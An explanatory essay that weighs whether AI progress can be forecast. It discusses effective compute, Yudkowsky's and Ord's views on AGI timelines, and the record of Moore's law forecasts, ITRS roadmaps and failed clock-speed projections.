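# Can AI progress be forecast when efficiency gains are hard to predict? Moore's law, algorithmic progress and the case for trend extrapolation

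## The claim and its three parts

AI forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of capability. Forecasters most often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do about the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Many forecasts start from trends that engineers have measured for decades in how many components fit on a chip, how much calculation a dollar buys, and how much calculation developers put into their largest systems.

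Some people think this effort is wasted. Their objection is an argument in three parts:

1. Nobody can predict gains in the efficiency of hardware and algorithms.
2. Those gains contribute more to AI progress than the inputs that people can predict, such as spending.
3. So careful forecasting tells us little more than a guess would.

Either premise, unpredictability or dominance, could be true without the other. Efficiency gains could be erratic but minor, or they could be steady and drive most of AI progress. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires assuming that a forecast with one poorly known input is no better than a guess.

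### Trends and effective compute

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming its past growth rate will continue. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places AI models from different years on one capability scale and finds growth of about 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units, for a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, since it ignores whatever drives the trend. The drivers could weaken, or AI systems could begin to speed up AI research.

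The method assumes that past trends will continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that similar extrapolations have worked reasonably well in neighbouring areas such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. It adds that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

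Forecasters usually state exponential growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. For a falling cost, the equivalent is a halving time. The most important quantity here is the computation used in training, in which a computer adjusts a model's numerical settings over many examples until its outputs improve. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of an earlier forecast.

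A raw count of FLOP leaves out improvements in method. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the computation, each FLOP has in effect become worth two. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 post on forecasting, breaks into components that multiply together:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

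Multiplying spending by computation per dollar gives physical compute, the number of FLOP the machines carry out. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and forecasters set it to 1 in a base year. The figures below describe a hypothetical laboratory over one year.

| | Base year | One year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the training run | 10 million dollars | 20 million dollars | 2× |
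| Computation per dollar | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5× |
| Physical compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Effective compute | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9× |

The laboratory carried out three times as many operations and got a result that would have taken nine times as many with the old methods. Ninefold growth in a year means doubling about every 3.8 months.

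Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so what each factor "contributes" in the dominance premise can be defined as its share of the total logarithm. In natural logarithms, the laboratory's growth is 2.20, of which 0.69 comes from spending, 0.41 from cheaper computation and 1.10 from better algorithms. The two kinds of efficiency gain account for about 68 per cent of the total, so the dominance premise would be true for this laboratory.

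Astral Codex Ten quotes estimates for real systems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold, allowing for rounding. That accounting lists the length of the training run as a separate factor, but the formula above already includes it in spending, because a longer run costs more money.

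### Yudkowsky's three factors

A well-known relative of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in 2021 as a partly imagined dialogue. In it he tells the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected a date for human-level AI from the growth of computing power, that the timing depends on three things:

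- the computing power available over time, which people can graph and which looks steady
- progress in knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to quantify
- a function that gives the computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

Yudkowsky pictures a rising line for the hardware available and a falling line for the hardware required to build AGI, which drops as knowledge of how to build AI accumulates. At some point the lines cross and somebody can build AGI, so he regards its eventual arrival as one of the rare predictable facts about the future. A forecaster would have to draw both lines to date the crossing, but the falling one depends on two functions that nobody can graph. Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate a prediction of when they cross.

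He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would show that the danger was growing but wouldn't give a date, since nobody knows what the minimum is today.

This argument does not need the dominance premise. A single unknown factor makes the product unpredictable, however much or little that factor has contributed to past growth. The argument is therefore harder to refute than the three-part claim, because no finding about the relative size of hardware and algorithmic gains would affect it. It also shows the flaw in the dominance premise as people usually state it, since a factor damages a forecast through its share of the uncertainty, which can differ widely from its share of the growth. A factor that reliably triples every year is easy to forecast, while one that barely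 grows can ruin the result if nobody knows its value to within a factor of a million.

But "any one factor" is too strong if it covers partial ignorance. Yudkowsky claims to know something about his two hidden factors. He is confident that the required hardware falls over time, and that an AGI could run on less computation than a human brain uses. He also rejects the method of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines but judges its dates too late, which is itself a kind of forecast.

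### Who holds which part

Yudkowsky holds that AGI will come but that its timing is close to unknowable until perhaps two years beforehand. Two later texts from the same circle repeat this claim. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years off. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first test was six years away.

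Anecdotes like these are easy to pick in hindsight, and neither man was extrapolating a measured trend. The same website has better evidence in the record of recent AI forecasts. In 2021, the community estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. The estimate moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 a year after that. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. These errors are serious, but they all underestimated the speed of progress, and forecasters can at least try to correct a consistent error.

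Jacob Cannell, who joined the dispute over Yudkowsky's essay, instead places most of the remaining uncertainty in algorithms. He argues that chips are approaching the physical limits of conventional computing and that the brain is at best already at those limits, so hardware comparable to a brain either exists or soon will. He adds that the important algorithmic advances tend to change how the amount of computation needed grows with the size of a problem, which a constant yearly percentage describes poorly.

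Neither Yudkowsky nor Cannell fully accepts the premise that efficiency gains are unpredictable. The premise covers both hardware and algorithms, but Yudkowsky calls the hardware graph steady and Cannell thinks the hardware question is nearly settled. Anyone defending the full premise has to show separately that hardware gains are unpredictable.

Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative comes close to parts of the claim. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says the best single summary of when advanced AI will arrive is "We don't know", and he warns against extrapolating trends that have no clear finish line. His example is the task time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Even if that trend continued perfectly, he argues, nobody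 knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. He also thinks that growth in the inputs may slow and that further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary.

Ord still offers a forecast in *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He gives a median of 2038 for AI with transformative effects and an 80 per cent interval that runs from 3 to 100 years. He concedes that a policymaker might fairly hear such a wide range as "no idea", but says it contains more information than that.

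*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar division. It argues that AI progress is very hard to forecast reliably because AI may speed up research while each further advance may take more effort than the last. But it also predicts that measuring, modelling and forecasting AI progress will become a substantial research field.

So none of these writers defends all three parts together. The closest match to the conclusion on its own is an objection that Astral Codex Ten attributes to unnamed critics, who say that probabilities are meaningless and merely hide the forecaster's ignorance. Alexander calls such positions "epistemic nihilism".

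### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Much of the disagreement comes from one word with three uses. A formula helps to keep them apart. If effective compute stands at E₀ today and grows at a steady logarithmic rate g, the number of years until it reaches a required amount R is

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/E_0)}{g}$$

**Nobody can say which idea will next make AI more efficient, or in which month.** When Moravec wrote in 1988, a programmer typically wrote a search procedure for chess and ran it, and *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that he could not have foreseen a field built on enormous training runs. But g could still be predictable, just as a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The comparison holds if progress is the sum of many modest inventions, but not if a few huge ones make up most of the total.

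**The average rate, g, is unknown.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that estimate algorithmic progress in language models at about 3-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 2-fold to 6-fold. Over five years, a 2-fold annual rate compounds to a 32-fold gain, a 3-fold rate to 243-fold and a 6-fold rate to 7,776-fold.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a still wider range for algorithmic progress. The paper estimates how much growth in effective compute would account for the growth of METR's time horizon, then subtracts the measured growth in training compute. The remainder, which it attributes to algorithmic progress, is 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.667 to 3.614. That is about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from just under 2-fold to 37-fold. The paper urges caution because its conversion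 from time horizon to compute is based on only two families of models.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some improvements save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so the measured rate depends on the baseline a researcher picks. Developers at the frontier see efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while smaller developers see gains much closer to those from hardware. If this is right, algorithmic efficiency depends partly on physical compute, and multiplying the two to get effective compute is an approximation.

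A wide range of possible rates of algorithmic progress shifts a forecast date less than the five-year totals suggest. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute and physical compute triples every year, AGI would arrive in 7.7 years with algorithmic gains of 2-fold a year, 6.3 years with 3-fold gains and 4.8 years with 6-fold gains.

**The amount needed, R, is unknown.** This is what Ord means by a trend without a finish line. We cannot learn R from better data on past efficiency gains. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and the requirement is a thousand times today's level, the wait is 3.1 years. If the requirement is a trillion times today's level, the wait is 12.6 years. Slower growth would widen the gap between the two waits.

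Yudkowsky's version is more fundamental, because he doubts that R is a fixed number at all. The formula measures the requirement in units of today's methods, as though a better algorithm only reduced the amount of computation needed. He expects the first AGI to use computation in a different way, and he suspects that today's designs would stop improving before they reached AGI, however large they grew. In that case no finite R exists for current methods, and the formula can't be applied.

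Each kind of ignorance weakens different forecasts. Estimating the effective compute available in 2030 requires a growth rate but not R, while estimating the date of AGI requires both. Showing that nobody foresaw a particular invention does not by itself show that the average rate is erratic or that R is unknown.

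## How forecasts of transistor density have been revised since 1965

Half of the claim that nobody can predict efficiency gains concerns hardware, and chipmaking has a long record for testing that half. Since 1965, engineers have published forecasts of how many transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, they could fit on a piece of silicon by a given date. They have revised those forecasts both up and down, and more than once they expected transistors to stop shrinking. Their accuracy is easy to misjudge because people use "Moore's law" for several quantities whose improvement slowed at different times.

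### Four quantities with one name

Manufacturers print many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer up. People who invoke Moore's law may mean any of these:

- the number of components on a chip, which rises when components shrink but also when chips get larger
- density, the number of components in a given area
- the number of components per chip at which each component costs least
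- the cost of a single transistor.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) for the trade magazine *Electronics*. He forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding components made each one cheaper. But manufacturers had to discard more of the complicated chips because of defects, and past a certain number of components this waste raised the cost per component. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

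The economist Kenneth Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, connects density to cost with an identity:

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of working silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area of silicon}}{\text{transistor}}$$

Every few years the industry introduces a new generation of manufacturing technology, known as a node. Each new node traditionally cut the length of the smallest printable feature by 30 per cent, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If a square centimetre of silicon costs no more to process than before, the cost of a transistor also halves. The cost then falls by 21 per cent a year if a new node arrives every three years, and by 29 per cent if one arrives every two. But if the processing cost per square centimetre doubled at each node, transistors would stop getting cheaper even though density kept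 doubling.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore's 1965 graph has only four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in successive years from 1962. Moore extended the yearly doubling for another ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change.

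In a 2005 interview with Intel, which he had co-founded, Moore counted nine doublings in those ten years rather than the ten he had forecast. The component count was therefore about half the forecast, although the doubling time was off by only about six weeks. Moore attributed the forecast's accuracy to luck. The comparison also makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because by 1975 he was plotting the most complex circuits on the market, which were not necessarily the ones with the cheapest components.

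Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then broke the growth down by source. Component counts had risen about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor in 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, because engineers had learned to waste less of the chip on insulation and wiring. On a logarithmic scale, as in the accounting of effective compute above, design had supplied about 42 per cent of the growth.

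Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, but he saw less room for improvement in design. The memory device behind his 1975 data point already packed its elements nearly as tightly as possible, and he thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow over the next few years, to a doubling about every two years by 1980. That rate is roughly consistent with the past contribution of larger chips and finer lines, which together had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months.

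Small changes in doubling time have large effects over a decade:

| Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 102-fold |
| 24 months | 32-fold |

Moore attributed the popular 18-month figure, which comes from neither of his own forecasts, to Dave House, an Intel colleague who combined the two-year doubling with faster transistors to predict computer performance. Flamm traces the figure to memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years from the mid-1970s.

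Extending the 1965 trend through the 1980s would have overestimated a decade's growth by a factor of 32. Moore avoided that error by breaking the trend into its causes and noticing that one was nearly exhausted. When asked in 2005 whether the doubling time was still two years, he said the industry was doing slightly better.

### The Red Brick Wall

In the 1990s the industry began to forecast collectively. The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a national roadmap in 1992, and at the end of the decade Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in to make it international. More than 800 experts worked on the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which set out what chipmakers would need over the next 15 years. Its main measure was the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in the repeating pattern of a memory chip. A smaller half-pitch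 allows a denser chip.

The contributors coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it in manufacturing, and called a barrier of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition placed a possible wall at a half-pitch of 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), which the industry expected to reach by 2005. In 2001 the contributors warned that the wall could come as early as 2003.

The wall had moved closer because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned, not because the outlook had worsened. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, reported that 130 nm had arrived a year early. The table compares the dates in the 2001 edition with those in the 1999 edition, which are taken from Semiconductor Digest (2001) and the publication's other coverage.

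| Half-pitch | Date in 1999 edition | Date in 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2005 | 2003 |
| 70 nm | 2008 | 2006 |
| 50 nm | 2011 | between 2007 and 2010 |
| 35 nm | 2014 | between 2010 and 2013 |

The revision was modest for such a long forecast. Interpolating between the dates in the 2001 edition gives a half-pitch of about 28 nm for 2014, compared with 35 nm in the earlier edition. Density varies with the inverse square of the half-pitch, so the expected density for 2014 rose by a factor of about 1.5.

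Shrinking continued past 100 nm. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) projected that production at 90 nm would begin as early as the first quarter of 2004, in line with the 2001 schedule. Between about 2000 and 2021, the density of leading chips rose roughly 300-fold, doubling about every two and a half years.

The problems behind the wall were real, though. The insulating layer inside each transistor, for example, had become so thin that current leaked through it. The ITRS contributors thought in 2001 that chips might need a different insulating material by around 2005, and Intel began selling chips with one in 2007. They also thought transistors of a new shape, such as the fin-like FinFET, might enter production by about 2007, and Intel made the change with its 22 nm node in 2012. The contributors had identified the obstacles and the kinds of solution that would work.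 They were years off on when particular inventions would arrive, but density kept growing anyway.

In a presentation on the roadmap, the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng (2002) gave a second definition of a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. By that definition, whether the wall stops progress depends partly on whether companies are willing to pay.

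Even when nodes arrived on time, they did not always deliver the full gain in density. By Intel's own figures, which Flamm reproduces, the average area per transistor fell by 38 per cent at each node from 130 nm to 22 nm, less than the 50 per cent expected under the traditional rule. At that rate, density grows 11-fold over five new nodes rather than 32-fold. Flamm suspects that Intel fitted a trend instead of reporting actual averages, since the reduction is identical every time.

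### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

By 2014 many people were again predicting the end of Moore's law, usually at the 7 nm node in about 2020. Design & Reuse's *28 nm* (2014), a blog post on a trade site, argued that the law had already ended in economic terms, because beyond the 28 nm node manufacturers could still make transistors smaller but not cheaper.

The argument came from Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of MonolithIC 3D. He had a commercial interest in the conclusion because his company works on stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. In *28nm Was Last Node of Moore's Law*, Or-Bach (2016) declared the prediction confirmed, based on a slide from Samsung.

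Better support came later from an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, described in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. A new node had previously cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Shah found that this stopped at 28 nm, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put into mass production in 2012, and that the cost had stayed flat since.

Flamm's identity helps to explain how costs could stall while density kept rising. Each new node made silicon more expensive to process, but the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per unit of area back down. The last such move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected to adopt 450-millimetre wafers at 22 nm, but it introduced that node without them, and by 2017 it was doubtful that the industry would ever adopt them. If area per transistor falls by 38 per cent at a node, transistors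 become more expensive when the processing cost per unit of area rises by more than 61 per cent.

Intel disputed that the stall was general, showing shareholders a breakdown in 2015 in which its own cost per transistor was still falling. Flamm finds signs of a slowdown in the prices of memory chips, chips made under contract and Intel processors, but he also reviews contrary evidence, most of it about Intel processors. The 28 nm claim is therefore most convincing for contract manufacturers such as TSMC, and it concerns only cost. It also does not establish how much computation a dollar buys, because designers can get more work out of each transistor.

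### Slower shrinking after 2014

Growth in transistor density also slowed. According to Flamm, new nodes arrived roughly every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years from then until 2014. Intel's next gap approached four years, because in 2017 the company did not expect to sell 10 nm processors before late 2018.

Node names had also become unreliable by then. In early 2017 TSMC was reportedly making what it called 10 nm chips for Apple, but many in the industry considered the process only half a generation ahead of Intel's previous node. This makes forecasts of named nodes hard to score, so physical measures such as half-pitch are safer.

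The ITRS was replaced by the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). As of 2021, the IRDS projected an 8 nm half-pitch for 2028, after which three-dimensional stacking would take over from shrinking. By about the end of 2025, the date for 8 nm had moved to 2033, further away than it had been in 2021, and the roadmap had added 7 nm for 2034. The 2001 roadmap planned for 22 nm in 2016 and a 30 per cent reduction every three years, a pace that would have brought the industry to 8 nm in about 2025.

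If finer lines were the only way to increase density, a five-year delay at that older pace would leave density lower by a factor of about three. But the IRDS links the delay partly to progress made in other ways. Companies now put several chips close together in one package, and they design circuits and manufacturing processes jointly. They can also move the power wiring to the back of a chip, which shrinks a block of logic without making any line thinner. It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from approaching a physical limit and how much from companies choosing easier improvements.

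Recent products suggest that the slowdown is real, whatever the cause. TSMC's 3 nm node of 2023 raised the density of the densest chips by about 35 per cent, whereas a full node was once expected to double it.

Memory density has improved more slowly than logic density. Processors keep the data they need most urgently in SRAM, a fast memory built into the same chip. TSMC and Intel claim about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their newest nodes, less than 20 per cent more than before. This gain, about a quarter of a doubling, followed a long period of almost no progress.

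Density growth slowed earlier in DRAM, a computer's main memory. Manufacturers used to quadruple the number of bits on a chip every three years, which is about a hundredfold increase per decade, partly by making the chips larger. Since around 2010, DRAM density has only about doubled per decade.

Engineers knew of the physical reason well before that. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and the ITRS contributors warned in 2001 that shrinking DRAM left less room for capacitors, which still had to hold a minimum charge. Manufacturers responded by making the capacitors taller and narrower, which gets harder with every generation. In 2021 several new kinds of memory looked like possible replacements, but little has been heard about most of them since, and the best known, 3D XPoint, is no longer on the market. The most likely way forward now is to build DRAM itself in layers.

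### Targets that coordinate an industry

The ITRS dates were partly targets, so a missed date is not simply a failed prediction. Contributors called the dates their best estimates of when leading companies would start production, but they also wrote the 2001 edition "in the spirit of a challenge", asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. They based the headline targets partly on the economic benefits of keeping up the historical pace, to offset the caution of individual working groups. They warned that treating every number as certain to come true would be "a serious mistake".

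These targets changed what companies did. According to Brooks, memory chip makers all knew when customers would expect the next size, and therefore when to have samples ready. Computer designers could plan products around parts that did not exist yet. Moore said in 2005 that the industry had turned his observation into a self-fulfilling prophecy, since any company that moved more slowly would fall behind.

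Coordination may even have raised the growth rate. In the early 1990s the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a roadmap to introduce new nodes sooner, and Flamm credits it with helping to shorten the cycle from three years to two. Gargini reported the same acceleration from inside Intel in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*.

Sceptics have a good reply to anyone who cites Moore's law as proof that technology is predictable. Chip density followed its forecasts partly because the industry spent heavily to make them come true, and no comparable body sets dated targets for AI algorithms. Moore's law is also famous because it worked, and people have mostly forgotten the other trends extrapolated from four data points that failed a few years later.

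Coordinating around a shared target did not bring 450-millimetre wafers into production or overcome the physical limits of DRAM capacitors. The decades of steady growth in density therefore also required technical problems that money could solve.

The claim that nobody can predict hardware gains is too strong for transistor density. Over half a century, the doubling time lengthened from one year to about two and a half, and Moore anticipated the largest change before it happened. Forecasters were much worse at predicting when the trend would end. In 2001, a planner who extended the density trend would have done far better than one who expected the Red Brick Wall to stop it. Twenty years later, a planner who trusted the IRDS date for 8 nm would have been at least five years too optimistic, judging by the industry's current schedule.

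## The clock-speed forecast that failed, and the turn to multicore chips

The roadmap's forecasts were good for density but bad for clock speed. A processor's circuits take one step with each pulse of its clock, so 1 gigahertz (GHz) means a billion steps a second. In 2005 the ITRS projected 73 GHz for 2020, but the fastest desktop processors on sale in 2020 peaked at a little over 5 GHz.

For decades, transistors switched faster as they got smaller, so many people came to use "Moore's law" for the speed of a processor as well as the number of components on it. Clock speeds stopped rising at their old pace in about 2004, while density kept growing.

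### Dennard scaling and how it ended

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by the same factor. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling: smaller transistors run faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. The computer scientist William Gropp, in *Moore’s Law and Dennard Scaling*, explains it with the formula for the power that a circuit uses in switching:

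$$P = \alpha C F V^2$$

Here C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit must move per volt), F is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, and α is the share of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle.

Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 times its old value. Capacitance per transistor also falls to 0.7 times its old value, and designers can cut the voltage by the same factor. Each transistor switches in 0.7 times the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.7², or about half. Since each transistor also takes up about half the area, the chip gets no hotter.

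All of this depends on the voltage, which is squared in the formula. The table shows the effect of one generation if the voltage can no longer fall.

| Change in one generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.5× | 0.5× | 0.5× |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Supply voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 1× |
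| Clock frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Power per unit area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should block current, but a little always gets through. Shrinking the transistor does not prevent this leakage, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases it roughly tenfold. Designers who cut the supply voltage had to lower the threshold too, or the transistor would switch too slowly. Leakage was tiny at first, so the early cuts added little leakage power. Later cuts would have wasted more power in leakage than they saved in switching.

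Small differences between chips made leakage harder to manage. In an industry presentation, Naffziger (2006) showed that top speed varied 1.25-fold between chips, while leakage current varied more than threefold. Designers could raise the voltage to gain speed, but power then rose with the square of the voltage.

The roadmap repeatedly postponed lower voltages. In 2001 it projected that high-performance processors would reach 0.5 volts in 2013. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) moved this to some time after 2018, and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) to some time after 2022. According to Gropp, the resulting "power wall" has held practical processors to around 4 GHz since 2006.

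### How the clock-speed forecasts fell

Up to the 2000 edition, the contributors assumed that the maximum clock frequency would double with each generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4, and designers supplied the other 1.4 by dividing the processor's work into more and shorter stages. A processor handles instructions in stages, like an assembly line, and each clock cycle has to last long enough for the slowest stage to finish. Shorter stages therefore allowed a faster clock with the same transistors.

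By 2001 they had nearly used up this second source of speed. Kahng's 2013 account of his working group's methods, *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, puts the practical limit at about 12 gate delays per cycle. A gate delay is the time a simple circuit takes to switch a standard load. In shorter cycles, overhead takes up too much of the time. The contributors therefore assumed that clocks would speed up only as fast as transistors did, by about 17 per cent a year. Moore had lowered his density forecast in 1975 by the same reasoning.

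The contributors still expected faster transistors to raise clock frequency. The 2005 edition projected that transistor delay would fall by 14.7 per cent a year from 2007, which would raise frequency by 17.2 per cent a year, since 1/(1 − 0.147) ≈ 1.172. Two years later they cut the growth rate to about 8 per cent and halved the starting frequency.

| Year | Clock speed projected in 2005 | Clock speed projected in 2007 |
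|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 15.1 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
| 2015 | 33.4 GHz | 8.5 GHz |
| 2020 | 73.1 GHz | 12.4 GHz |

The two projections for 2020 differ by a factor of nearly six. Slower growth accounts for a factor of three and the lower starting point for a factor of two. The error in the starting point is more embarrassing, because that point was only two years away when it was forecast in 2005.

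A further cut followed in the 2009–2011 revision round. By then, transistor design specialists had concluded that even a 13 per cent yearly gain in switching speed would cause too much leakage. Kahng gives 4 per cent as the likely growth in clock frequency from 2013, while Gropp's lecture gives 4.3 per cent and dates the change to 2012.

A clock speed of 4.7 GHz in 2007 would reach about 51 GHz by 2022 if it grew by 17.2 per cent a year, about 15 GHz at 8 per cent, and about 8.5 GHz at 4 per cent. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2022 reached 5.8 GHz, and only in short bursts on a couple of its cores. Even the lowest of the three rates was too high, since an increase from 4.7 to 5.8 GHz is growth of about 1.4 per cent a year.

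The projections also misled people outside the industry. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil printed a chart in which clock speeds rise exponentially until 2016. His source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, lists all the figures from 2001 onwards as data from the roadmap's 2002 update, although most of them were projections. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber note in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that actual growth fell well short of the chart.

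They also defend Kurzweil's broader position. He usually argues from computation per dollar, which by their figures was still growing exponentially several years after clock speeds stalled. A forecast of clock speed can therefore fail badly even when a forecast of total computation holds.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Engineers had known about the physical cause for thirty years. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage current below the threshold voltage does not improve when a transistor shrinks. In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi judged that leakage would stay manageable until 2004, the last year their guidelines covered. Also in 1995, Jan Rabaey warned students in his textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* that power was becoming the dominant concern and that no replacement technology was in sight.

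The roadmap's contributors knew about the power problem too. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) describes power and cost as strong limits on chip size, and says that designers could not use extra logic efficiently because the package could not handle the heat. But the contributors applied this limit to the amount of logic on a chip, not to the chip's speed. When they listed reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling, they mentioned heat only as an objection to dividing the work into very many stages. They added a general power limit to the list in 2007, with figures between 120 and 200 watts per chip in different parts of the roadmap.

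A reader could have found the problem in the 2005 edition with the power formula alone. Between 2008 and 2013, ITRS has clock frequency rising 2.1-fold and transistor density 3.2-fold on a chip of constant size. Voltage falls only from 1.0 to 0.9 volts, and maximum power stays at 198 watts. If capacitance per transistor shrinks in line with gate length, which falls from 23 to 13 nm, switching power should rise about threefold:

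$$2.1 \times 3.2 \times 0.57 \times 0.9^2 \approx 3.1$$

To stay within 198 watts, the average transistor would have had to switch in only a third as many clock cycles as before. This rough estimate leaves out leakage, which would have added to the power draw.

It was much harder to predict whether someone would find a way around the problem. Around 2000, engineers were worried about current leaking through the insulating layer and through transistors that were meant to be off. A new insulating material dealt with the first kind of leakage in 2007, but the second still kept engineers from lowering the voltage. Someone who understood the physics perfectly in 2000 could have named both obstacles without knowing which one would last.

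There was also a warning in the chips themselves, whose clock speeds had already begun to depart from the trend when the 2005 edition of the roadmap extended it. In a chart from Gropp's lecture, the roadmap's projections match the fastest chips reasonably well until 2004, when processors hit a lasting ceiling of about 3 GHz.

### Predictions or targets

The contributors may never have believed the higher numbers. A researcher who later reviewed the successive editions asked several people in the industry whether contributors to the earlier ones had failed to predict the breakdown, or had set ambitious targets until they had to admit defeat. Most replies addressed only the technical causes. Dennard wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost. He thought Texas Instruments had quit much too early.

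His answer is based more on payoffs than on probabilities. A company that prepares for faster chips and doesn't get them wastes some research money, while one that wrongly prepares for stagnation may lose its market. It can therefore make sense to work towards a speed that has only a 30 per cent chance of being reached, even though that speed would be a poor forecast.

The roadmap can be read as a prediction or as a set of requirements. The foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends" over 15 years. But in his 2002 presentation, Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the process. For the 2000 update, the ITRS committee built its tables on the "most aggressive" of three scenarios for shrinking. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) reports that the need to meet performance and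 leakage targets drove that edition's transistor projections.

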